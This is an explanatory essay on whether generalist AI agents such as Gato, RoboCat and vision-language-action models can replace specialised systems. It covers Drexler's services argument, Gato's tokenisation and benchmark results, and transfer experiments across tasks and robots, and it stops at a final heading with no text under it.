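# Generalist multi-task agents, from Gato to vision-language-action models, and whether one model can replace many specialised ones

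## What would it take for one model to replace many specialised AI services?

A generalist agent is a single neural network, with one set of weights, that performs many different kinds of task. It might play a video game, describe a photograph, hold a conversation and move a robot arm. Gato, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022, is the best-known early example. Its main successors are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The older approach, still common, is to build a separate system for each job, such as recognising faces, translating text or running one gripper on one assembly line.

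In 2019 K. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even very advanced AI would remain a large collection of task-focused services, with no general agent at the centre. Language models have since provided some evidence against this view, because one chatbot now does the work of many separate text programs. Generalist agents test whether one model can also replace specialists in action and control, where the case for specialists is stronger.

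### The basic terms

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. For a robot arm that stacks blocks, the policy is usually a neural network that receives a camera image and the current joint angles and outputs a small movement for each joint, many times a second. We write π(a | o, g) for the probability of action a, given observation o and goal g ("put the red block on the blue one"). Training builds one goal, or a narrow family of goals, into a specialist policy, while a generalist policy takes g as part of its input, so the same weights can stack blocks and then sort cutlery.

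In imitation learning, a person steers the arm through a few hundred successful stacks, and training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more probable, by raising the sum of log π(a | o, g) over every recorded step. In reinforcement learning (RL), the arm tries actions without demonstrations and receives a numerical reward, say 1 if the block stays on and 0 if it falls. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. This can take a huge number of tries, so engineers often train the policy in a physics simulator and then move it to a real arm, which is called sim-to-real.

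Many generalists are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are small units drawn from a fixed list. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. A joint angle can also become a token if we divide its range into a few hundred bins and use the bin number. Once words, image patches and movements are in one sequence, a single network can train on all of them.

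The arm's embodiment is its physical body, including its joints, cameras and gripper. If a suction cup replaces the two-finger gripper, much of what the policy learned about grasping may no longer apply. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on narrower data, such as training a network that has already learned from many robots on fifty demonstrations of block stacking. A model that works without fine-tuning works "out of the box". Transfer is the effect that training on some tasks has on performance at others. Practice at placing cups might make the arm better at placing blocks (positive transfer) or worse (negative transfer). Distillation trains one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. For example, ten policies, each good with one shape of block, could serve as teachers for a single network that handles all ten shapes.

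### Drexler's picture of many services

The fullest case for many systems over one is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length technical report. Its basic unit is the AI service, a task performed for a client. In a 2018 talk with the same title, Drexler also said that a service runs in bounded time with bounded resources. Translating a book and driving someone to an address both fit this description. He calls the scheme Comprehensive AI Services, and says that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI).

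On this view, general ability belongs to the pool of services rather than to any single service, because the pool includes services that develop new ones. If nobody has a system that stacks blocks, the development services build, test and release one without having to change any existing system.

The argument depends on a distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. In humans the two usually go together, but Drexler points out that an expert who lost the ability to form new long-term memories would still be an expert. Software developers routinely separate them. They can train a system in one place, on experience pooled from many machines, and release a fixed product that learns nothing further. A very general learning method therefore does not have to produce a very general product,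 and could instead produce a thousand narrow ones.

Drexler concludes from this that AGI agents, meaning single autonomous systems that improve themselves and pursue open-ended goals, offer "no compelling value". This is his best-known claim. He argues that people value AI for the particular things it does, and no particular service needs every possible competence. Meeting open-ended demand does require the ability to keep adding competences, but development services already provide that. He also argues that a single agent adds complexity. Either design must contain all the functions that general ability requires, but the single agent must also compress them into one opaque system, which he thinks brings little benefit.

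A generalist policy with fixed weights is not an AGI agent in this sense (whether Gato is an agent at all is disputed), so even a very good one would leave much of that argument unrefuted. It is much more relevant to some simpler engineering doubts in the same report. Drexler thought it implausible that training one system end to end on both witty conversation and skilful driving was the best way to achieve them, given that transfer was proving difficult even between similar video games. He would also have been surprised if any one network architecture turned out best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. In the talk, he imagined a single learner trained on organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked what its reward function could be and why anyone would consider all that one task.

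He did leave room for broad services. In one of the report's images, services are tiles covering a space of tasks, and more general services are larger tiles. A translation service might draw on wide knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but only translate. It remains unclear how general a service can become before splitting it into narrower ones is cheaper or works better.

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Eric Drexler's report, gave a reason to expect services that each cover many tasks. Humans use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many AI services turn out to need similar faculties, merging them into one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Ngo also doubted that complex tasks split cleanly into parts with interfaces that people can specify,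 and noted that end-to-end training was already beating hand-designed divisions of labour on fairly simple problems. He still found it plausible that services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly everything, and he disagreed with Drexler mainly about what would happen after that.

### What foundation models changed

A month after Drexler's report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Drexler had not anticipated in his report how developers would build the models that followed. They trained one network, called a foundation model, at great expense on a broad mass of text and then adapted it cheaply to many uses.

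In 2023, Drexler revisited his 2019 report, in which he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. He acknowledged that language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He granted that a single system can perform broad functions and that this undercuts his complexity argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He still held that the services model fits the world well at an abstract level, because developers adapt the general model to particular roles through fine-tuning, RL and prompts, which improves performance, lowers cost and makes behaviour more reliable. He summarised this as "Generality facilitates specialization." He conceded less about RL systems, which he said had benefited from unspecialised pre-training but stayed specialised in practical use.

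The same year, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett criticised the report mainly for omitting foundation models. It gave him the impression of an economy that trains a new model from scratch for every task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. He objected that this would waste vast sums once training becomes expensive. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion, nearly all of it spent on the first. Barnett still expected specialisation, but because of running costs, which are higher for large general models. A firm that only needs translation will want to shrink the model until it does translation acceptably and little else.

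One commenter replied to Barnett that the trend was towards a single unified system, since every copy of GPT-4 had the same weights, the same memories from training and largely the same values. The commenter wrote that Drexler had described a modular world of AI products that combine like businesses in an economy, but the field had produced three big laboratories with three big models. Barnett answered that GPT-4 did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals and was still a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

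This disagreement is partly about what counts as a service. If a service is a role, then a chatbot with a translation prompt is a translation service, and GPT-4 is almost fully consistent with Drexler's picture. But GPT-4 is strong evidence against that picture if a service has to be a separately built system. Drexler's 2023 position keeps the roles and gives up much of the separate construction. That revision is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any general model can be described afterwards as a collection of services. Evidence about robots and games is most useful for questions about construction, such as how many networks a set of tasks needs and how much each network costs.

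### Why control is a harder test than text

The success of one model at many text tasks may not carry over to robots. The most obvious difference is data, since language models could be trained on text already on the internet, but there is no comparable store of joint angles and grip forces. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates the shortfall at 100,000 years of data. According to the abstract of a talk at NYU, the figure comes from converting the word and image tokens used to train large vision-language models into time (presumably the time a person would take to read and view them). Collecting that much data would take 1,000 robots a century of recording day and night.

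The comparison is loose because an hour of reading and an hour of stacking blocks aren't equivalent amounts of data. A robot policy may also need less data than a chatbot, especially if it starts from a model already trained on web data, which is the idea behind VLAs. But web data does little to make up for the shortage of real-world interaction data for manipulation and dexterity, where success depends on things like friction. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) describes this interaction data as the scarcest kind.

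Roboticists disagree about the remedy. The Robot Report describes Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA as among those who expect the methods that worked for chatbots to give humanoid robots broad skills within a few years. Goldberg doubts it will happen that quickly. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he favours using conventional engineering to get robots working commercially, so that they collect data on the job. If he is right, hand-built specialised systems would contribute to developing a generalist, at least for a while.

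Control also has deadlines. A policy that corrects the arm's position 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. A late correction may be wrong because the block has slipped in the meantime, while a two-second delay doesn't change a chatbot's answer. Size helps a model to be general, but larger networks usually take longer to run, so engineers have a reason to use a smaller one for the fast corrections.

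Different robots need different commands, whereas a language model can output the same English on any computer. A seven-joint arm needs seven numbers at each step, a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg needs twelve, and a value of 0.3 may turn an elbow on one and a hip on the other. A model that controls both has to identify which robot it is controlling, and training data from one may be of little use for the other.

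Physical errors also accumulate. Suppose an imitation-trained policy makes a mistake on 1% of the steps that resemble its demonstrations, and a stacking task takes 100 steps. If the arm recovers from each mistake immediately, it will make one bad move per attempt on average. If instead a mistake pushes the arm into a position that no demonstration covered, and every later move is bad as well, the expected number of bad moves rises to about 37. While mistakes are rare, the number of bad moves in this second case grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long has about four times as many. Real policies fall somewhere between the two cases. Text generators can drift in a similar way, but a user can delete a bad paragraph and cannot undo a robot breaking a glass.

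### Five conditions for replacement

"Replace" can mean anything from matching a specialist in one demonstration to making all specialists unnecessary. This section defines it with five conditions for judging the evidence. The conditions come from neither Drexler nor his critics, though each bears on something they disagree about.

1. **Parity with specialists on the same tasks.** The generalist stacks blocks as reliably as a policy built for stacking blocks, on the same robot with the same blocks. A lot depends on which specialist stands on the other side. Beating a small network trained on the same demonstrations is a much lower bar than matching the best stacking system anyone has built.

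2. **No tuning per task.** One set of weights does everything out of the box, and only the instruction changes. If stacking needs its own fine-tuning run and placing cups needs another, the owner ends up maintaining two models with a common ancestor. Barnett expects that outcome, and Drexler can claim it as a form of his own.

3. **Positive transfer, or success at new tasks.** Training on cups makes the arm better with blocks, or lets it handle a shape that appeared in no demonstration. Without this a generalist is mostly a container for skills that happen to share memory. Ngo's argument for merging services depends on it, because shared faculties save effort only if learning in one place pays off in another.

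4. **No need for specialists to produce the training data.** A generalist can learn by copying policies that RL has trained one task at a time. The specialists have then left the robot but not the laboratory, and every new skill begins with building another of them. Demonstrations by people do not break this condition, though they bring back the problem of scarce data.

5. **One system at run time.** No separate controller underneath keeps the robot balanced, and no planner above breaks "tidy the table" into steps. (The electronics that turn a target angle into motor current do not count, since a specialist needs them too.)

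Drexler would expect the last of these to fail. He argued in 2019 that broadly capable systems coordinate narrower ones, and in the later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he judges that compound systems of many components have become dominant in AI. But components can also merge. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which combined choosing moves and evaluating positions in a single network. According to CSET, better single models improve compound systems, and compound systems suggest what the next single model could absorb. A robot's need for a separate balance controller this year may therefore be weak evidence of how its successor will be designed.

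A model can meet some of these conditions and miss others, and which ones it meets matters more than how many. A model that needs tuning for each task but meets the other conditions still takes over the most expensive part of development, as in Barnett's arithmetic. One that matches a hundred specialists by copying them simplifies what runs on the robot but doesn't reduce the cost of training those specialists. A model that performs slightly worse than specialists might still replace them where jobs are too varied or too small for anyone to pay for a dedicated system.

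## How does Gato do 604 tasks with one network, and how well?

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a network that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks without tuning it separately for any of them. Of these, 596 are control tasks, such as Atari games, simulated robots and one real robot arm. The other eight are datasets of text or of images with text. The network is a fairly ordinary transformer, and most of the design work went into turning these different kinds of data into one kind of sequence.

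### Turning everything into tokens

A standard tokeniser splits text into pieces from a list of 32,000, and each piece becomes an integer from 0 to 31,999. Button presses in a game are already integers, so Gato uses them more or less as they are. Gato cuts images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small convolutional network turns each square into a vector that takes up one place in the sequence, as a piece of text does.

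Joint angles, forces and other continuous readings need more care, because some are tiny and others run into the hundreds. Gato first compresses them with a mu-law function, a type of formula that telephone engineers use for sound:

F(x) = sign(x) · log(100·|x| + 1) / log(100·256 + 1)

The function keeps the sign of the reading and replaces its size with a logarithm, scaled so that a reading of 256 becomes 1. Gato clips anything larger. It then divides the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the bin number to get the token, so that it doesn't overlap with the text tokens. The logarithm makes the resolution finer near zero. Readings of 1.0 and 1.1 are five bins apart, while 100.0 and 100.1 fall into the same bin. Gato doesn't apply the logarithm to motor commands, because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of its environments.

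Each time step consists of the observation's tokens, a separator and the action's tokens, in that order, and an episode is a sequence of time steps. This format lets one network control robots that need different commands. A robot with more joints uses more tokens per time step, but the network needs no new input or output layer for it.

### One loss for every task

Gato learns in the same way as a language model, by predicting the next token. For a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the loss is

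Loss = − Σ m(k) · log p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

At each position k, p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of p is the loss at that position, which is near zero when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0. The sum includes only positions where the mask m(k) is 1, which are the text and action tokens. The mask is 0 for images and sensor readings, so the network takes in observations without having to predict them. On control data, this is the ordinary imitation-learning objective, with the action split into several tokens.

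DeepMind did not test whether also predicting observations would help. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) tested this with JAT, an open model similar to Gato but less than a sixth of its size. On six tasks, giving observations a weight of 0.005 in the loss raised the average score from 94.5% to 99.1% of the expert's. When observations counted as much as actions, learning got somewhat worse.

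The network has 1.2 billion parameters in 24 layers. Training ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in total.

The network also needs an input that identifies the task, since the same arm in front of the same table might be used for several. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with part of another episode in which the same expert did the same task. Half of these excerpts came from the end of the episode, where the finished result is visible. At test time, the user puts part of a successful demonstration in the same place. The weights stay fixed, and the demonstration serves as the goal g in π(a | o, g).

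A prompt may not always be necessary. JAT runs without one and usually still does the right task, presumably because most tasks look different from one another, as a maze does from a racing game. It does worse on Meta-World, a set of simulated arm tasks that share the same sensor and action formats. JAT did not learn some of these at all, including basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the network could not identify the task, but they did not confirm this.

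### A worked example with the real arm

The real-robot task comes from a DeepMind benchmark introduced in *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (Lee, Devin and colleagues, 2021). An arm has 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green one in the way. It chooses an action 20 times a second, so an attempt lasts 400 steps. The objects are 3D-printed shapes, many with slanted or nearly round sides. Sometimes the arm has to use the red object to tip the blue one onto a better face before it can stack them.

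Each step takes 156 tokens. Two cameras each supply an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which is cut into 16-pixel squares to give 8 × 8 = 64 patches, so the two images take up 128 tokens. The sensor readings add 22, going by the list that Lee and colleagues give for their simulated camera-based policy: seven joint angles, seven numbers for the pose of the wrist, seven for the pose of the point between the fingers, and one for how far the fingers are open. The separator adds 1 and the action adds 5, with three numbers for the hand's velocity, one for its rotation about the vertical, and one for the gripper.

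*A Generalist Agent* does not state the total of 156 tokens per step, but the size of its dataset is consistent with it. The real-robot data contain about 980 million tokens in 15,700 episodes, or roughly 62,400 tokens per episode. At 400 steps per episode, that is about 156 tokens per step.

At 156 tokens per step, a context of 1,024 tokens holds about 6.6 steps, or about a third of a second at 20 steps a second. A demonstration that fills the context therefore shows at most a third of a second of a stacking task that takes 20 seconds. Images take up 82% of the tokens. JAT uses one position in the sequence for each observation and one for each action, which makes its window 19 times as long as Gato's on Atari and more than 25 times as long on Meta-World.

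Google DeepMind's announcement of the model, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), describes how Gato runs. The system tokenises the prompt and appends the first observation. The network then samples the action one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. The system decodes the finished action, sends it to the robot or game, appends the new observation and starts again. Suppose a robot arm's hand should rise at 0.035 metres per second. That is half the arm's limit of 0.07, so the command is 0.5, which falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Four more tokens complete the action.

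On a real arm, each step of this loop has to finish within 50 milliseconds. Generating the five action tokens one at a time would take five passes through the network, leaving less than 10 milliseconds for each after allowing time for cameras and communication. For the real-robot tests, DeepMind therefore cut the context to a single step and sampled all five tokens in parallel. The design allows a third of a second of context, but on the physical arm Gato had no memory of earlier steps and no room for a demonstration.

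The same deadline kept Gato small. DeepMind chose about 1.2 billion parameters because that was roughly the largest network that could control the arm in real time. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had 175 billion. Gato's captions and chat replies have no such deadline, but they had to come from the same small network. Separate services don't have this problem, since each can be as large as its own deadline permits. This seems a real disadvantage of putting everything into one network, and Drexler doesn't dwell on it in his 2019 arguments about complexity.

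A conventional controller converts the hand velocity from Gato into joint velocities for the motors and keeps the arm from hitting the walls of its basket. Lee and colleagues' specialists use the same kind of controller, so Gato is no less a single system at run time than they are.

### Where the training data came from

Control data make up 85.3% of Gato's training by sampling weight, and text and images make up the other 14.7%. A sampling weight is the chance that a training sequence comes from a given source, which can differ widely from that source's share of the stored data. The control data total about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly three times what the network processed during training. The 51 main Atari games contribute only 1.26 billion of those tokens but have a weight of 9.5%, so Gato went through its Atari data about 40 times.

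Most of the simulated control data came from specialist RL agents, which DeepMind recorded while they were learning. For Atari, it trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million steps. It then kept only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert return, which is the agent's highest average return over a long run of consecutive episodes.

In BabyAI, an agent moves around a grid and follows written instructions, such as fetching a ball of a given colour. Gato's demonstrations for these tasks came from a bot supplied with the environment. According to Gallouédec and colleagues, who used the same bot, it can access the full state of the grid, while the learning agent sees only part of it.

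The stacking data shows how much work one of the 604 tasks can require. Lee and colleagues, whose project produced the data, first used RL in simulation to train an expert, which received the exact position of every object and a reward for each stage from reaching to letting go. Learning from camera images instead was about ten times slower. They then trained a camera-based student to copy the expert. The student acted in a thousand parallel simulations with random colours, lighting and friction, while the expert supplied the correct action for every situation the student reached. These corrections help with the accumulating errors described earlier. On the unseen test shapes in simulation, a student that only copied recordings of the expert succeeded 41.2% of the time, against 56.0% for one that received corrections. Finally, they ran the student on real arms to collect more episodes.

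Gato therefore fails the fourth condition, because specialists produced most of its simulated control data.

### How well it does

DeepMind's headline result is that Gato scores above half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. The scale runs from 0 for an agent that acts at random to 100 for the expert. If random play earns 100 points, the expert 1,100 and Gato 600, then Gato is at 50%. (The eight text and image datasets have no expert agent, so the measure can only apply to the 596 control tasks.)

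Gato's results are good evidence that one network can learn hundreds of tasks to some degree, but weak evidence that it can match the experts. When each attempt at a task either succeeds or fails, half the expert's score means roughly half as many successes, which few people would accept from a replacement.

The count also depends on which tasks are on the list. Of the 596 control tasks, 254 come from DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D mazes and puzzles, and another 110 come from variants of a single suite of simulated bodies. The main Atari games make up less than a tenth of them. Gato's average score varies between groups of tasks, at 93.2% of expert score on BabyAI, 87.0% on Meta-World, 63.6% on the simulated bodies and 30.9% on Atari.

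The percentage also depends on how strong the expert is. In the Atari game Asterix, JAT's expert scored about 3,700 points, while R2D2, a strong RL agent from 2019, reached 999,153. A perfect copy of JAT's expert would therefore get 100% measured against that expert, but less than 0.4% measured against R2D2. For this reason, little can be concluded from JAT's Atari average of 31.1% being slightly above Gato's. Gallouédec and colleagues advise great caution with the comparison, since they used different experts and had to estimate the random scores. The result also depends on the type of average. JAT's Atari score drops to 14.1% under the interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the results, so a few games with very high scores are raising the 31.1% average.

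Comparisons with named specialists are more useful. Gato succeeds 75% of the time on BabyAI's hardest level. Two published models were trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations. The older one reached 77% and the newer one 90%.

DeepMind tested Gato on the real arm with five sets of objects whose shapes it had not trained on. The table compares its average success rate with Lee and colleagues' results for the same sets.

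| Method | Success on unseen shapes |
|---|---|
| Specialist, offline RL on recorded real attempts | 55.6% |
| Specialist, straight from simulation | 51.9% |
| Hand-written script | 51.2% |
| Gato | 50.2% |
| Specialist, imitation of successful real attempts | 49.0% |

DeepMind compared Gato with the last of these, and the two are about equal, since a gap of 1.2 points is well within chance for around 1,000 attempts each. The comparison is reasonable because both learn by copying successful episodes, although Gato also had 387,000 simulated episodes to learn from. But that specialist is the weakest in the table. The best one used offline RL, which learns from recorded failures as well as successes, and scored about five points higher than Gato.

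The script ignores the objects' shapes and follows a fixed routine of reaching, gripping, lifting and letting go. It had the advantage of a tracking system that gave it the objects' positions, and Lee and colleagues had tuned it on the test objects, but matching it is still a modest result for either kind of learned policy. Shapes outside the training set were hard for all of them. When Lee and colleagues let a specialist train on the five test sets, its success rate rose to 81.6%.

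Gato's block stacking is impressive in one respect, because the same weights also play Atari games and caption images. Sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks did not visibly hurt its stacking.

Gato is much weaker at conversation. *A Generalist Agent* describes its replies as often superficial or factually wrong, which is unsurprising for a network this small that was trained mostly on control. JAT, which is even smaller, completes "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book". Neither model could have replaced even the dedicated chatbots of 2022.

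### Two narrower networks for comparison

DeepMind also trained two networks of the same design, each on a single family of tasks. Each covers about fifty tasks, so they are not strict specialists, but comparing them with Gato helps to show how much of its shortfall comes from its breadth.

The first small network learned all 50 Meta-World tasks by copying 50 single-task RL experts. It has 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's, and succeeds 96.6% of the time on average. Gato's 87.0% is a percentage of expert score, not a success rate, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Gato also had information from the physics simulator that the small network lacked. Still, the result shows that a small network trained to imitate experts on tokenised data can handle fifty manipulation tasks almost perfectly.

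The Atari comparison is cleaner because the Atari-only network is as large as Gato. Gato matches or beats the average human score on 23 of 51 games, while the Atari-only network does so on 44. On the other seven, the RL experts that the network imitated also scored below the average human. The Atari-only network therefore reached human level on every game where the experts did, so the limits of imitation cannot explain why Gato fell short on 21 of those games.

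DeepMind attributes the gap to limited capacity. Gato has to divide its 1.2 billion parameters among all its tasks, so a larger version should close some of the gap. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from other explanations. The Atari-only network trained entirely on Atari, while those games made up only about a tenth of Gato's training, and Gato's other tasks may have interfered with what it learned about them. Forty passes through the Atari data make a lack of practice less likely, but don't rule it out.

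Later work suggests that one network playing many games need not do worse than separate specialised agents. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) presents ScaleZero, a single agent that learns 26 Atari games by RL, without expert recordings. Its mean score is higher than that of 26 separate agents, each trained on one game with UniZero, a strong single-task method. However, a few games can raise a mean considerably, as JAT's scores showed. Because all 26 tasks are Atari games, the result is also better evidence of how much the Atari-only network might improve than of whether one network can learn Gato's much wider mixture without performing worse.

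## Does learning many tasks together help with each of them?

Gato did worse at Atari than a network of the same size trained only on Atari, so learning many tasks seems to have hurt its performance there. Ngo's case for merging services and the third condition for replacement both depend on the opposite effect, in which practice at one task improves performance at others. Experiments since 2022 have produced both outcomes, sometimes within one paper, and the conditions that favour each are now fairly clear.

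### How shared training can help or harm

When one network trains on several tasks, every task changes the same weights. Let Lᵢ be the loss on task i, wᵢ the task's share of the training data, and gᵢ the gradient of Lᵢ, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises Lᵢ fastest. Each training step moves the weights a small distance against the weighted sum of all the gradients. For a step of size η, the loss on task i changes by about

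ΔLᵢ ≈ −η · ( wᵢ·|gᵢ|² + Σ wⱼ·(gᵢ · gⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all the other tasks j. The part with |gᵢ|² is progress from the task's own data, and the sum is the effect of everything else. The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ is positive if two tasks need similar changes to the weights and negative if they need opposing ones.

Suppose two tasks have equal shares of the training data and gradients of length 1, and the learning rate is η. If the gradients point the same way, the loss on each task falls by η per step, as fast as if it trained alone. If they are at right angles, each loss falls by η/2, because half the data is irrelevant to each task. At 120 degrees each loss falls by η/4, and if the gradients point in opposite directions, neither loss falls.

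Joint training never beats separate training in this example, because the arithmetic only covers loss on the training data. Joint training helps when a task has little data of its own. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations of stacking soon memorises them, and after that a lower training loss no longer means better stacking. From other tasks' data, the network can learn things that 50 demonstrations don't show clearly enough, such as how objects look from different angles.

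A network may also lack the capacity to represent several good policies, even if their gradients rarely conflict. In that case, a larger network should close the gap.

To measure transfer, researchers change only the pretraining data and keep the architecture, fine-tuning data and final test the same. A network with broad pretraining can beat one trained from scratch (starting from random weights) and still lose to one pretrained on a few closely related tasks. Testing whether breadth helps therefore requires a comparison with narrower pretraining, because beating a network trained from scratch shows only that pretraining is useful.

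### Gato on tasks left out of its training

DeepMind ran this kind of experiment with a 364-million-parameter version of Gato, about a third of the full size. It left four tasks out of the pretraining data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a Meta-World assembly task for a simulated arm, collecting apples in the right order in a DeepMind Lab maze, and the Atari game Boxing. For each task, it compared networks pretrained on all the remaining data, on the same domain only (other Atari games for Boxing), on text and images only, and not at all. It fine-tuned each network on between one and 1,000 expert episodes of the new task.

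Pretraining on all the data worked best for the cart and assembly tasks, followed by pretraining on data from the same domain. The margin was small for assembly but held at every amount of fine-tuning data. Pretraining on only text and images did not help on the cart task and made the assembly result worse than training from scratch.

In the maze, same-domain pretraining already came close to the maximum reward of 19, so adding other data could barely improve the score. Pretraining on text and images did give better results than no pretraining. *A Generalist Agent* suggests that this is because the maze, although simulated, looks fairly natural.

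In Boxing, the network that started from random weights did better than all three pretrained ones. DeepMind attributes this to Boxing looking very different from the rest of the data. If so, it must also look very different from the other Atari games, since pretraining on those didn't help either.

The broader pretraining therefore beat the narrower pretraining on two of the four tasks. In both, the network receives numerical readings and no camera images. This is modest support for positive transfer, but four tasks are too few to say much about the other 600.

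Boxing does not show that games in general fail to transfer. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one 200-million-parameter transformer on 41 Atari games and found that it adapted quickly to games outside its training set, with very little data. The recordings came from RL agents at every stage of learning, so much of the play was poor. To avoid copying the poor play, the network first predicts how many points it will earn from here on and then chooses an action to match. At test time, the system favours high predictions by multiplying the probability of each return R by

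exp( 10 · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

A return at the top of the range gets about 22,000 times the weight of one at the bottom, although a return to which the network assigns zero probability is still never sampled. The network's interquartile mean score across the 41 games was 126% of human level, compared with 101% for the play in its training data.

Agents that specialised in a single game still scored higher, but they used other learning methods, so the gap does not isolate the effect of sharing one model across games. One conventional offline RL method did poorly when trained on all the games at once, which suggests that how much tasks interfere with each other depends partly on the learning algorithm.

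The same difficulty arose with JAT, which was trained on a wider mixture. Gallouédec and colleagues describe learning very different tasks together as a primary challenge, because the tasks differ in difficulty, amount of data and how precise the actions must be. They adjusted how often each task appeared and how much it counted in the loss, but call this only a partial solution.

### Stacking blue on green

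Gato's most striking fine-tuning result comes from the real robot arm. All of its stacking data showed a red object being stacked on a blue one. DeepMind then collected 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned the full-size Gato on them along with some simulated examples. Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a policy trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%). The policy trained from scratch usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes picked it up, but almost never stacked it stably.

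This shows that 500 demonstrations are far too few to train a new policy from scratch, and that pretraining makes up most of the shortfall. Atari and text may have contributed nothing, because Gato had already trained on hundreds of thousands of successful stacks and the baseline had trained on none. The experiment did not include a network pretrained only on stacking, which is the comparison needed to tell whether the other tasks helped.

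DeepMind made that comparison in simulation, using the 364-million-parameter networks and the ordinary red-on-blue task. Pretraining only on data from the task's own domain worked best overall. Even a network pretrained only on simulated bodies, such as walkers, beat the one pretrained on everything, both before fine-tuning and after a lot of it.

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind model, allows a similar comparison on the real arm. It uses Gato's transformer at the same size but trained only on robot arms. One version trained on just 98 variations of stacking and building, again without any blue-on-green stacking on the real arm. It succeeded 88% of the time after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations, and 82% after fine-tuning on 100. The models also differ in other ways, since RoboCat uses a pretrained image encoder and takes a picture of the finished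 task as its goal. But these results give little reason to think that training on games and conversations helped Gato stack.

The full RoboCat trained on 240 manipulation tasks. Bousmalis and colleagues compared it with strong pretrained vision networks, training a separate copy for each task on the same successful episodes. RoboCat beat them on the vast majority of tasks, and its lead was largest on the real arms, where data were limited. In simulated stacking, where data were plentiful, the single-task networks were competitive.

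Model size also mattered. A 364-million-parameter RoboCat did about as well as the full 1.18-billion-parameter model on simulated stacking, but worse than the single-task networks on tower building. The full model beat those networks on both towers and pyramids. Both models were trained on the same data, which suggests that the smaller one fell short on towers because it lacked capacity.

On the real-world stacking benchmark, with shapes from the training set, RoboCat averaged 80%, against 79% for the specialists that learned by imitation and 78% for Gato. But RoboCat was 12 points better than the specialists on one set of objects and 20 points worse on another.

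### Pooling data from many robots

RoboCat used three kinds of arm in one company's laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recorded attempts by 22 kinds of robot, and trained models on the part covering nine robot arms.

Open X-Embodiment's smaller model, RT-1-X, has 35 million parameters and the same architecture as Google's earlier RT-1. The paper compares RT-1 trained on one laboratory's data with the same network trained on data pooled from many laboratories. On five robots with small datasets, the pooled version's average success rate was 1.5 times that of the single-laboratory version. On four of the five, it also beat the policy that the laboratory had developed for its own data.

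The result reversed on robots with large datasets. The table also includes RT-2-X, a VLA with 55 billion parameters.

| Robot and test site | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

O'Neill and colleagues interpret the RT-1-X results as underfitting, with 35 million parameters too few for so much varied data. RT-2-X avoids the loss, but it beats the robot-specific RT-1 at only one of the three sites and roughly equals it at the other two. It also had web pretraining that RT-1 lacked, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of pooling data.

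Two 55-billion-parameter models, RT-2 and RT-2-X, were tested on Google's robot. RT-2 had trained on data from that robot, and RT-2-X on data pooled from several robots. They did equally well on unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, at 62% and 61%. On skills that appeared only in recordings of another robot, the WidowX, RT-2 succeeded 27.3% of the time and RT-2-X 75.8%. RT-2-X's score dropped to 42.8% when the researchers removed the WidowX data from the pool, so much of the gain came from training on the other robot's data. A 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2-X scored 14.5%.

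This is some of the best evidence for positive transfer between robots. The gain was large for skills missing from the robot's own data and close to zero for what that data already covered.

### When more robot data makes things worse

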